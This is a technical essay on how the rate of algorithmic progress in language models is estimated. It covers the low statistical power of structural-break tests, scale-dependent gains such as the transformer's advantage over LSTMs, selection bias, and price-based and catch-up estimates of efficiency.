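
For a break in the middle of the record, the standard error of the change in slope is 4 times that of a single slope fitted to the whole record. Each half has half the points, which raises the standard error of its slope by a factor of √2, and covers half the time, which doubles it. Taking the difference between two equally uncertain slopes multiplies the standard error by another √2, and √2 × 2 × √2 = 4.

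A break near the end of the record is much harder to detect, because the later slope is estimated from little data. When 80% of the record comes before the break, the standard error of the estimated change in slope is about 8 times that of a single trend fitted to the whole record. When 90% does, it is about 18 times. These figures assume that the trend lines before and after the break meet. If the level can also jump at the break, the ratios rise to about 11 and 32.

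The first version of the study gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is yearly log growth of 0.99, with an interval of 0.58 to 1.85. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the implied standard error of the average slope is about 0.32. The standard error for a change in slope at the middle of the record is four times as large, or about 1.3. The middle is the start of 2018 if the data run from the beginning of 2012 to the end of 2023.

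A complete halt would change log growth by 0.99, or about 0.77 standard errors. The usual 5% test requires an estimated change of at least 1.96 standard errors, so it would detect a halt only about 12% of the time. That is not much higher than its 5% false-alarm rate when progress is steady.

| Position of the break | Approximate date | Standard error of the change | Chance of detecting a complete halt | Data needed to detect a halving 80% of the time |
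|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the record | Start of 2018 | 1.3 | 12% | 50 times as much |
| 80% | Mid-2021 | 2.5 | 7% | 200 times as much |
| 90% | Late 2022 | 6.0 | 5% | 1,100 times as much |

The last column uses the standard rule that a change's true size must be about 2.8 standard errors for a test to detect it 80% of the time. A halving changes log growth by about 0.5, so the standard error would have to fall from 1.3 to about 0.18, roughly a seventh of its size. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of data points, so this would take about 50 times as much data over the same span, or over 11,000 usable models instead of the 231 that Ho and colleagues had. A longer record would help more, because it adds both points and time. But at the same number of models per year, it would still have to cover about 45 years, with the halving in the middle.

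The test also could not have reliably detected a slowdown, only a very large speedup. With a standard error of 1.3, it could reliably detect only changes of about 3.6 or more in log growth. A speedup can in principle be that large, but it would mean going from 2.7× to about 100× a year. Log growth started at 0.99, so a slowdown could lower it by at most 0.99, unless newer methods were worse than older ones.

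This weakens the argument against the two rival explanations. An estimated change near zero, roughly what Ho and colleagues found at the 2018 cutoff, is about 1.1 times as likely under steady progress as under a halving of the rate, and about 1.3 times as likely as under a complete halt. Someone who considered a halving and a steady pace equally likely before seeing the test should still consider them almost equally likely afterwards. The MIT article accurately says that the calculations gave no evidence of a speedup or slowdown in algorithmic improvements, but they would probably have given none whether or not the pace had changed.

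The corrected data in the NeurIPS version make a slowdown harder to detect. The 90% interval for the doubling time, 3.3 to 11.3 months, implies a standard error of about 0.54 for annual log growth and about 2.2 for a change in that rate midway through the period. The estimated rate is higher, so a halt would be a bigger change, but the standard error grew by more. The chance of detecting a halt falls to about 10%, and detecting a halving of the rate would take about 80 times as much data.

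### What the approximation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the line is fitted to evenly spaced, independent points. The real data differ in some ways that raise the answer and others that lower it.

The most important correction is that multiplying the whole standard error by four overstates the uncertainty of the change, so the test is more sensitive than that calculation implies. The study's equation gives the growth of data efficiency as q/β and uses the same scaling exponent β before and after the cutoff. An error in β therefore partly cancels when the two periods are compared, as an error in k does in Epoch AI's estimates.

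The shared part may be large. In the first version β was 0.040, with a 95% interval of 0.023 to 0.062. Moving β across that range with everything else fixed changes total log growth from about 1.6 to 0.6, which on its own would account for most of the published interval. Removing the shared part entirely would leave a standard error of about 0.20, or 0.8 for a change in the middle. The chance of detecting a halt would then be about 23%, and detecting a halving would take about 20 times as much data. These estimates are optimistic, because errors in β and q are probably related and do not separate so cleanly.

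Models from the same paper tend to have similar errors, which makes a slowdown harder to detect. Ho and colleagues estimated the correlation at about 0.45, so the three models per paper that they allowed in the main analysis provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. When they kept all the models and modelled the correlation directly, the first version's doubling time hardly changed, at 8.1 months, but the interval widened to 2.9 to 13.8 months. That implies a standard error of about 0.58 in log growth, compared with 0.32 in the main analysis. With the larger standard error, the chance of detecting a halt midway through the record drops to about 7%.

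The effect of uneven dates depends on where the break lies. Ho and colleagues note that data are sparse before 2017. The rate before an early cutoff is therefore less certain than the formula assumes, which is a reason for caution about the pronounced difference at 2017. Data are more plentiful around a late break, so it would be somewhat easier to find than the table suggests. The published interval also extends further on the fast side than on the slow side, which a single standard error does not reflect.

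The equation itself is another difficulty, as Anson Ho, one of the study's two lead authors, discussed in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Modelling progress as a function of the date alone implies that every lab has equally good algorithms at any given time, which Ho calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill, whose time-horizon estimate appeared in the previous section, has argued that this could make the estimated rate much too high or too low. By that argument, true growth could be as little as a ninth of what one of Ho's papers estimated. A ninth of 0.99 is 0.11, or about 12% a year. If progress were that slow, a complete halt would be a tiny change, and a test with anything like the present error margin would have almost no chance of detecting it.

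Ho and colleagues also refitted the equation to the 127 models that were not transformers, about half the data, to see whether the transformer was driving the trend. Most of these models were recurrent networks. In the paper's first version, the central estimate of the doubling time was 8.8 months, close to the main result, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A doubling time of −30.6 months means that efficiency halved every 30.6 months. The corresponding 90% interval in the NeurIPS version is −11.7 to 8.0 months.

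These intervals are hard to read because the doubling time is the reciprocal of the rate of progress. As progress slows towards zero, the doubling time grows without limit, and once progress turns slightly negative, it becomes a large negative number. Read literally, the interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months therefore includes a doubling time of one day but excludes an infinite doubling time, which would mean no progress. The sensible conclusion is that the data from non-transformer models alone are not enough to tell whether methods had improved. Ho and colleagues call the estimate extremely noisy and no longer statistically significant.

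This example is harsher than the split test because the refit had to estimate every constant from the smaller sample, while the two periods of the split test share their constants. But the split test has to show that two uncertain rates differ, which is harder than showing that progress happened in each period.

### When nobody knows the date of the break

The calculation so far assumes the analyst chose the break date before looking at the data. In practice, people usually suspect a slowdown because recent results look disappointing, or they try several dates and report the most striking one. Both habits raise the chance of a false alarm.

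The oil shock of 1974 is economists' classic example of a test date suggested by the data. It seems an obvious date to test for a slowdown in economic growth partly because growth slowed afterwards, so an ordinary test at that date looks for the same pattern that suggested the test. The year 2017 raises a similar problem for language models. It is a natural cutoff because the transformer appeared then, but the transformer became famous because it improved results on benchmarks like those in the dataset.

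Searching over dates makes a false positive more likely. If progress is steady, a test at one pre-chosen date has a 5% chance of exceeding 1.96 standard errors. If the analyst instead takes the largest change found at any cutoff from 2016 to 2020, the chance is about 10%. It would be about 23% if the five tests were independent, but they overlap heavily. The pronounced difference at 2017 is the largest of the five, so it deserves less weight than it would as a single planned comparison.

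Statisticians deal with this by making the search part of the test. They calculate the evidence for a break at every candidate date, take the largest value, and ask how large that maximum would typically be if nothing had changed. This is called a sup test, from "supremum". The maximum of many noisy values is usually larger than the value at a single date chosen in advance, so the threshold for detecting a break has to be higher. Donald Andrews worked out the distribution of the maximum in 1993 and published a table of these thresholds, called critical values. In 1998 Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks at unknown dates.

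Small errors in a test's critical values matter. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) corrected the row of critical values for tests in which eight parameters can change at once. The old values were too low, so with the usual range of candidate dates, a test that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so 8.4% of the time.

Searching for the date of a bend in a straight trend raises the threshold for detecting one. The higher threshold can be estimated from how quickly the evidence varies from one candidate date to the next. If the search covers the middle 70% of the record, the threshold rises from 1.96 to about 2.5 standard errors. Detecting a halving of the rate of progress midway through the record then takes about 75 times as much data as Ho and colleagues had, up from about 50 times. The chance of detecting a complete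 halt, only 12% at the lower threshold, falls further.

Limiting the search to the middle 70% of the sample is standard practice. Hansen's lecture slides *Structural Breaks* (2012) recommend leaving out the first and last 15%, because estimates and tests are misleading when the proposed break is too close to either end. The manual for *estat sbsingle*, a command in the statistics package Stata, credits Andrews with the 15% figure, for use when researchers have no better information.

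This rule makes it hard to tell whether progress is slowing now. In a record that runs from 2012 to the end of 2023, the latest break the test can consider is in early 2022, and the estimate of a break there would have a standard error about 11 times that of the average slope. A slowdown must therefore be nearly two years old before the test can consider it, and much older before the test has a reasonable chance of detecting it. Having too little data before a possible break causes the same problem. When Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in 2026, it noted that one of its four measures had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break with much power.

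Errors in real data cause further problems because they can persist. A lab that is ahead of the trend this year will often be ahead next year too, since it builds each model on the last. If such errors accumulate, the series wanders, and a fitted break will often appear where there is none. Perron and Zhu (2005), in *Structural breaks with deterministic and stochastic trends*, worked out how estimates behave when a trend changes slope at an unknown date, both for errors that fade and for errors that accumulate. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews' critical values performed poorly when explanatory variables were highly persistent and when the size of the errors varied. Efficiency data may well have both features, because model sizes grow steadily and some figures are far better documented than others. O'Reilly and Whelan recommended simulating the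 critical values from the data at hand, with a method called the wild bootstrap.

In a 2025 study of capability scores, Epoch AI tested how quickly its index would reveal a sudden acceleration whose date was unknown. It generated artificial benchmark results in which capabilities began to improve two, four or eight times as fast, then fitted two lines with an estimated break date. It counted an acceleration as detected when the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set ratio. With moderate noise and every model accelerating, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long.

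The method can detect an acceleration within months, despite the discouraging arithmetic above, because it requires little evidence to report one. When Epoch AI generated data with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The rule uses the ratio of two slopes without accounting for the uncertainty in each slope or the search for the best date. At the 38% average, if one record in five contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, 60% of its alarms would still be false. Epoch AI called the method fairly ad hoc and recommended it only for flagging possible accelerations that other evidence could confirm.

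Epoch AI did not test the method on slowdowns, and used it to look for changes in capability, which is easier to track than algorithmic efficiency. Estimating efficiency also requires knowing how much compute went into each model and how much capability improves with compute. Both add noise, and noise delayed detection most in the simulations.

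## Does the measured rate depend on how much compute is used?

Most of the estimates so far treat a better algorithm as a fixed multiplier on compute, the same for small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by training old and new designs at a range of sizes, and it did not hold for the biggest improvement of the period, the transformer. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the recurrent design it replaced, grows with the size of the training run. The measured rate of progress therefore depends partly on how fast developers scale up, and it can fall when scaling slows even if researchers keep finding improvements at the same pace.

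### Gains that grow with compute

The compute-equivalent gain becomes a function of compute, f(C), as soon as two algorithms follow scaling laws of different steepness. Over the range that researchers usually study, loss falls towards a floor as a power of compute:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the floor, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. The exponent α sets how quickly extra compute lowers the loss. Suppose a new algorithm reaches some loss with compute C. Solving for the compute that the old algorithm would need to reach the same loss, and dividing by C, gives

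gain = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α_old) × C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, the last power is zero, so the gain is constant and the two loss curves are parallel lines on a logarithmic graph. If the new algorithm has the larger exponent, the lines move apart and the gain keeps growing with C. Such an improvement is a scale-dependent innovation. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a study of how smaller developers catch up with leading ones, treats it as equivalent to multiplying the growth rate of compute.

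### The scaling experiments

Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of model on C4, a large collection of web text. The modern transformer used components common in current models, and the historical one replaced four of them with older versions. The LSTM had a single layer, because a two-layer version did worse at every size. They trained every model on 40 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. The best learning rate changes with model size, so they tried eight rates at each of 11 sizes in short trial runs and fitted a curve to predict the best rate at other sizes. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips.

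They set the floor E at 1.9 and fitted the other two constants for each family.

| Model family | Parameters | Exponent α | Coefficient A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 1.6–29 million | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| Historical transformer | 1.6–29 million | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM | 1.6–20.5 million | 0.067 | 39.7 |

The two transformers' curves are nearly parallel. By the formula above, ten times as much compute raises the modern transformer's advantage over the historical one by only about 11%, but it raises the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM about 2.4-fold (0.093/0.067 − 1 ≈ 0.39, and 10^0.39 ≈ 2.4).

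The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3. This is an easy target, equivalent to being unsure among about 200 equally likely next tokens, and a modern transformer reaches it with roughly 10^15 FLOP. The transformer's advantage was 29-fold at a harder target and about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared.

The paper also treats as scale-dependent a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that a more even division works better, a rule now named after their model, Chinchilla. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model about 5.4 times larger and the dataset 1.9 times larger, while the Chinchilla rule makes them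 about 2.8 and 3.5 times larger.

The two rules give similar results in moderately small runs, but the gap widens as compute increases. Using a formula they derived, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to Chinchilla's rule gives a gain of about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4× at 10^22 and 18× at 10^24. They calculated these gains by assuming DeepMind's fitted loss equation is correct, not by training models. Ho and colleagues had made a similar calculation, estimating a two- to fourfold gain for the leading models of their time.

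### Three totals for the same decade

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, and estimated a total gain of 3,360× since 2012. Ho and colleagues' eight-month doubling time implies about 22,000×. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues' total is only about 76×. They got this by multiplying the 7.9× from their experiments by published estimates for three things they had not tested: 2× for mixture-of-experts models (which activate only part of the network for each token), 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. They suggest that a decade of algorithmic progress could have been worth only 20× to a developer limited to 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32× from Moore's law.

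These totals are not quite comparable, because they include different components and cover different periods. The 3,360× leaves out datasets and tokenizers, which the small-scale total includes. Adding them at the same 3× and 1.6× would give about 16,000×, close to the 22,000×. But the 22,000× covers only about 9.6 years of eight-month doublings, while Gundlach and colleagues spread the 3,360× over about eleven years, at 2.1× a year. Eleven years of eight-month doublings would give about 90,000×. Neither adjustment makes the comparison very informative, because 2.1× a year is already inside Ho and colleagues' original interval of 1.8× to 6.4×. The small-scale total of 76× works out at about 1.5× a year over eleven years, which is below that interval.

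The total has also shrunk as the study has been revised. An early version reached over 20,000× by extending the curves to about 10^23 FLOP. In their abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for 6,930× between 2012 and 2023, about twice their current figure for the same years.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, used the early version to show how much of the rate comes from scaling. With compute growing as it did historically, the gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400×, a doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain was 155×, a doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of it came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The rate also depends on the period over which the gain is spread. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho converted about the same total gain into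 2.23× a year, a doubling time of about 10 months, which implies that he spread it over about 12 years instead of eight.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The large totals depend on extending curves far beyond the experiments. Ho described the researchers as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" and noted that the scale dependence might change with scale. The LSTM extrapolation is even longer. A 3,360-fold advantage for a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP implies that an LSTM would need about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to match it. The largest LSTM in the experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate assumes that a straight line continues for more than eight orders of magnitude.

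Random error in the fits is a minor concern, since the 95% intervals on the exponents are no wider than ±0.001. Setting the floor E anywhere from 1.6 to 2.2 also changes the results relatively little. Gundlach and colleagues worry more about tuning. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. A thorough search for good settings at every size might give the LSTM a steeper curve, which would shrink both the gap and its growth. The exponents also depend on the data and the tokenizer. The modern transformer's exponent of 0.093 agrees with the range of 0.092 to 0.106 from an earlier study that used the same tokenizer and similar text, but Hoffmann and colleagues' own curve has an exponent of 0.154.

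To see how much this matters, Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25%. When they kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and tilted the curve around that point, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed the exponent and left the coefficient A alone, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The first range is more useful because changing the exponent alone also shifts the predicted losses in the range where they had measurements. But 25% is a scenario they chose, and the data don't show that the true error is smaller.

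The first range implies that the exponent of C in the gain formula could be between about 0.25 and 0.55. Even at the low end, the scale effect would be substantial.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) provides some outside support for the size of the 2017 gain. It compared the compute behind the original transformer with that of the best translation systems of the day. The base transformer matched or beat the best earlier English-to-French system with about 20 times less compute, and the larger version matched a group of combined models with about 50 times less. The resulting estimate of 20× to 50× is somewhat below 77× and is for a different task and different competitors, but it comes from full-sized systems of the period and needs no extrapolation.

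Ho accepts that scale dependence partly explains the fast measured progress, and thinks better data explains the rest. He doubts that scale explains everything mainly because capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and better data would explain that more easily.

### Some gains shrink with scale

Sanderson and colleagues also sorted innovations into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at every size. They then trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and counted how many steps each variant needed to match the baseline's final loss.

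| Change to the baseline | Expected type | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both of the above plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The two compute-dependent changes made training less efficient in the small model and only slightly less efficient in the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. Neither produced a real gain, so the experiment shows that the penalty shrank but doesn't test the claimed benefit at large scale. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size, so in these runs they depended on scale too, but in the opposite direction. The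 experiment compared only two sizes, and the fall may partly reflect how early in training it compared them, since training stopped after 50,000 steps and the full-size model needs about 600,000 to converge.

The gains from better optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters based on its errors, have also been found to grow with scale in some cases and shrink in others. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), two new optimizers saved more compute relative to the standard one as models grew, up to about 40%. Muon, another recent optimizer, also beat the standard one, but by less at larger scales. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering training data helps small runs but eventually hurts very large ones.

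Benchmark scores seem to show the reverse of Gundlach and colleagues' pattern. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and found the largest reductions in compute well below the frontier. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when they included small ones. Progress shared across the whole field accounted for a 7.5-fold gain over the same period.

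This is weaker evidence against scale dependence than it seems. The 50-fold and 8,000-fold figures follow the most efficient model at each date, and that model's efficiency depends heavily on its developer's own techniques and on how it was specialised. Models from the same developer differed 41-fold in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles. The 7.5× figure comes from an equation with one return to compute for all periods, so it assumes a constant multiplier and cannot test that assumption. Epoch AI could not test for scale dependence with its capability index either, because too few of its starting models covered a wide enough range of compute.

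Progress at a fixed, modest target can also be faster than Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale total suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. Matching GPT-2 is a much harder target than a loss of 5.3, and the years are different, so the two results can both be right. Still, the GPT-2 result counts against the claim that small-scale progress is always slow.

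### The choice of reference

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which old algorithm serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Compared with LSTMs, the gain grows by about 63% a year. Compared with dense transformers, which use the whole network for every token, the gain is a constant 2×, so the growth rate is 0%. Measured against LSTMs, progress therefore appears rapid, even though the series includes no new algorithmic ideas after the first model.

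The 63% comes from the transformer's existing advantage growing with scale. A researcher who compares new models with a fixed old algorithm can therefore keep measuring exponential progress for as long as compute grows, even if the newest models are no more efficient than last year's.

The 0% figure is less certain than the argument it illustrates, because Gundlach and colleagues treated the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant 2×. Forethought cites two other studies in which that gain keeps growing with compute. One estimates 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20 FLOP. If either is right, the same models would also show growth against dense transformers, but the two estimates are too far apart to say how much.

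### A slowdown with no loss of ideas

All of this matters most when the growth of compute changes. Let s be the power of C in the gain formula. Against a fixed reference,

measured log growth = s × log growth of compute + log growth from new ideas

Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 63% a year corresponds to s of about 0.35 if compute grows 4.1× a year. The rounded exponents from their experiments imply 0.39, which would give 73%. If compute growth dropped to 2× a year and nothing else changed, measured progress would fall from 63% to 27% a year, and the doubling time would lengthen from 17 months to 35.

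| Reference algorithm | s | Compute grows 4.1× a year | Compute grows 2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.35 | 63% a year | 27% a year |
| Transformer under Kaplan's rule, at 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | 0.38 | about 70% | about 30% |
| Dense transformer | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The log growth of compute halves, from 1.41 to 0.69, so the log growth of measured progress also halves, whatever the value of s. Ho and colleagues' split test would have needed about 50 times more data to detect a slowdown this large. A drop in compute growth is a realistic worry, since OpenAI, for example, delayed scaling up its pretraining.

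The measured rate would fall less if some of the progress came from new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues' overall rate of 2.1× a year is a log growth of 0.74. If 0.49 of that came from scaling and 0.25 from new ideas, the same drop in compute growth would reduce the total to 0.49, or 1.6× a year. An analyst could try to correct for this by subtracting the scaling part, but the correction is uncertain. If s is between 0.25 and 0.55, the drop in compute growth lowers measured log growth by 0.18 to 0.39. That range is 0.21 wide, almost as large as the whole contribution from new ideas in the example, so an analyst could miss a real halving of that contribution.

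Whether to call this a slowdown depends on the purpose. A forecast of effective compute at the frontier should count the fall as real, and it adds to the slower growth of compute itself. Measured against LSTMs, effective compute would have grown about 6.7× a year before the change and 2.5× after it. But the fall is misleading as evidence about whether researchers are running out of improvements.

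Scale dependence can also hide a slowdown. Compute growth sped up around 2018, which should have raised the measured rate of algorithmic progress if much of it depended on scale. Ho and colleagues found the rate only slightly faster after 2018. That result is consistent with new ideas coming more slowly while faster scaling made up the difference, but it is hardly evidence of this, because their test had little power to detect a change. Their equation also controls for model size and data, so part of any scale effect would appear in the estimates for those variables rather than in the estimate for time.

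Slower compute scaling might also affect how quickly researchers find new algorithmic improvements. Forethought argues that scale-dependent improvements become easier to notice as runs get bigger, because their advantage over a well-tuned baseline grows, so less compute would mean fewer discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues consider the constant-multiplier model misspecified and suggest that algorithms may favour large scale because compute was growing. If so, researchers with flat compute budgets might turn to improvements that work at the scale they have. These two effects work in opposite directions, and none of the experiments described here can show which is larger.

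### When better labs use different amounts of compute

Compute can also distort the estimates, even if every innovation is a fixed multiplier, because Ho and colleagues' equation ignores differences between labs at the same date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that how much compute a lab uses probably depends on how good its algorithms are. The growth in model size over time does not by itself bias the estimates, because the usual equations include both date and scale.

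If labs with better algorithms also train on more data, the equation attributes some of the improvement from algorithms to data, so it overestimates the value of data and underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress. If those labs instead use less data, because they can lead the market without more, the errors are reversed. Whitfill considers both cases plausible.

Whitfill estimates the size of the error using the data exponent β. Controlled experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Using 0.37 cuts their estimated rate to about a ninth, the figure Ho cites. Whitfill calls this a first pass and notes that the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset.

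Whitfill also simulated the bias, using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data and a true log growth of 0.45 a year. The estimated rate was 0.165 when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 0.93 when it was −0.5. He warns that the exact magnitudes depend on his assumption about how much labs differ.

A constant bias would do little harm to a test for a change of pace, but this one is not constant. Whitfill's formula for the bias rearranges to

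measured rate = g − κ × (g + d)

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the true rate, g, and on the yearly log growth of training data, d. It also depends on κ, which captures the link between a lab's data and its algorithms and is positive if better labs use more data. Whitfill's simulated results imply that d is about 0.95 and that κ is about 0.20 in the first case and −0.34 in the second. If data growth then halved while g stayed at 0.45, the measured rate would rise from 0.165 to about 0.26 in the first case and fall from 0.93 to about 0.77 in the second. The same slowdown in data growth would therefore produce a false speedup or a false slowdown in measured progress, depending on the sign of κ, which nobody has measured.

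The bias would also shift if κ changed, for example because leading labs began using better algorithms to save compute after years of using them alongside ever larger runs. To address the bias, Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding historical cases where something unrelated to algorithm quality changed a lab's compute.

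## Does the measured rate depend on the benchmark and on which models are counted?

Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 30% a year to about 60-fold a year, depending on how performance is measured and which models are compared. Ho and colleagues used next-word prediction on Wikipedia and news text. Others have used scores on exams and coding tasks, the price of running a model, or the smallest training run that matches an earlier model's score. These choices also affect whether and when the pace appears to have changed.

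### What text prediction leaves out

A text-prediction benchmark measures what a model learned in pretraining. Since 2024, much of the effort at leading companies has gone into reasoning training, a form of post-training that rewards a model for reaching correct answers after working through a problem at length. This training does not aim to improve next-word prediction, so it hardly affects a record like Ho and colleagues'. However, it greatly raises scores on mathematics, science and coding tests. Ho and Berg estimated for Epoch AI in 2025 that reasoning training improved models about as much as ten times more pretraining compute would.

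The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, on top of V3, which it had released less than a month earlier. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and R1 4.0 × 10^24, so the extra training added less than a fifth to the total. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), V3 scores 133.1 and R1 139.7. GPT-4 and GPT-5 appear on both the ECI and the older *Rosetta Stone* scale, and their scores imply that about 23 ECI points equal one unit on that scale. Using this rough conversion and the *Rosetta Stone* study's three values for the return to compute, R1's 6.6 extra points correspond to 4 to 11 times more training compute.

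METR's time horizons give a smaller figure for the same two models. The horizon rose from about 18 minutes for V3 to 27 minutes for R1, which is equivalent to 2.3 times more compute at the elasticity Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used. However, the error margins on the two horizons overlap heavily. The measured value of one improvement therefore ranges from almost nothing to about tenfold, depending on the benchmark.

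If researchers shift effort from pretraining to post-training, efficiency measured by text prediction will slow even when total progress does not. With a capability index, a real slowdown in pretraining can go unnoticed as long as post-training makes up the difference.

Reasoning models generate far more text per answer than other models, so part of their advantage comes from compute used when they run. An efficiency estimate that divides capability scores by training compute alone therefore attributes the whole gain to better training.

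### Estimates from falling prices

Prices reflect the cost of running a model, which training compute does not measure. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) used token prices from April 2024 to late 2025 to calculate the cost of running each model through a whole benchmark, then estimated how fast that cost fell for a given score. The resulting rates were lower than earlier estimates based on price per token, which ranged from 10× to 1,000× a year, partly because a newer model can cost less per token but use many more tokens.

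Among models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones, the cost fell about 5× a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and about 12× a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. Better chips and competition between sellers account for some of that. Counting only open-weight models is meant to remove the effect of competition, because any company can download and host them, so they should sell at close to cost. Assuming that hardware costs fall 30% a year is meant to remove the effect of chips. With both adjustments, the cost fell a little over 3× a year on both benchmarks.

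| Open-weight models, after the hardware adjustment | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Only models that improved on earlier ones | 3.2× (1.5×–6.8×) | 3.3× (1.4×–7.9×) |
| All models | 0.85× (0.4×–1.7×) | 1.9× (1.0×–3.6×) |

The ranges are 90% intervals. With every open-weight model included, efficiency on the science questions appears to have fallen slightly. Gundlach and colleagues don't read this as slower progress, because many developers aim for speed or for skills that these benchmarks don't cover. That is a reasonable defence of the first row, but it means the 3× describes a select group of models and could change if that group became smaller or less typical, without any change in algorithms.

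The measured rate depends on the level of performance as much as on the selection of models. Before any adjustment for hardware, the price of models in the highest band of science scores fell 31× a year, against 1.7× in the lowest. A sample split equally between these two bands would show an average fall of about 7× a year. If only a quarter of the sample came from the top band, the average would be 3.5×, a third less in log growth, even though prices in each band were falling as fast as before.

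The price series is also far too short to show a slowdown. The interval for open-weight models on the science questions implies a standard error of about 0.45 in yearly log growth. By the approximation used earlier for Ho and colleagues' data, the standard error of an estimated change in growth halfway through the series would be about 1.8. A complete halt would lower log growth by only 1.2, so the chance of detecting it would be around 10%. The hardware adjustment is also fixed, so if chips stopped getting cheaper, prices would fall more slowly and the method would wrongly show a slowdown in algorithmic progress.

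### Catching up is easier than leading

A third group of estimates measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers can match an existing capability with less training compute. Frontier progress is how much new algorithms improve the best models for a given growth in compute. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because the original model and the one that matches it both exist. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how an old algorithm would have performed with far more compute than anyone used with it.

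One analysis of models released between March 2023 and September 2025 used Epoch AI's compute estimates and Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of about ten benchmarks. It repeated Epoch AI's direct check at a series of score thresholds, each time fitting a line to the models that reached the threshold with less compute than any earlier model. The median threshold gave a 16-fold reduction in compute per year, and a weighted mean gave 57-fold. After combining these results with earlier studies, the author estimated a reduction of about 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

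The difference between the median and the mean comes largely from one threshold, a score of 45, where compute appeared to fall about 30,000-fold a year. The trend there starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with far less. The same kind of pairing distorted Epoch AI's checks. Leaving out this threshold reduces the weighted mean from 57× to about 25×. When the analysis included models with less reliable compute estimates, compute appeared to fall more than 10^16-fold a year at another threshold.

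Critics also objected that the method favors recent models, which would make catch-up look too fast. Developers increasingly train for well-known benchmarks, and benchmark questions leak into training data over time, so a newer model may match an older one's score without matching its ability. Newer models are also more likely to use long reasoning, which shifts compute from training to use. Even so, a leading critic agreed that 3× a year was too low for catch-up, and predicted that the compute needed to match a strong September 2025 model would fall about 13-fold in a year.

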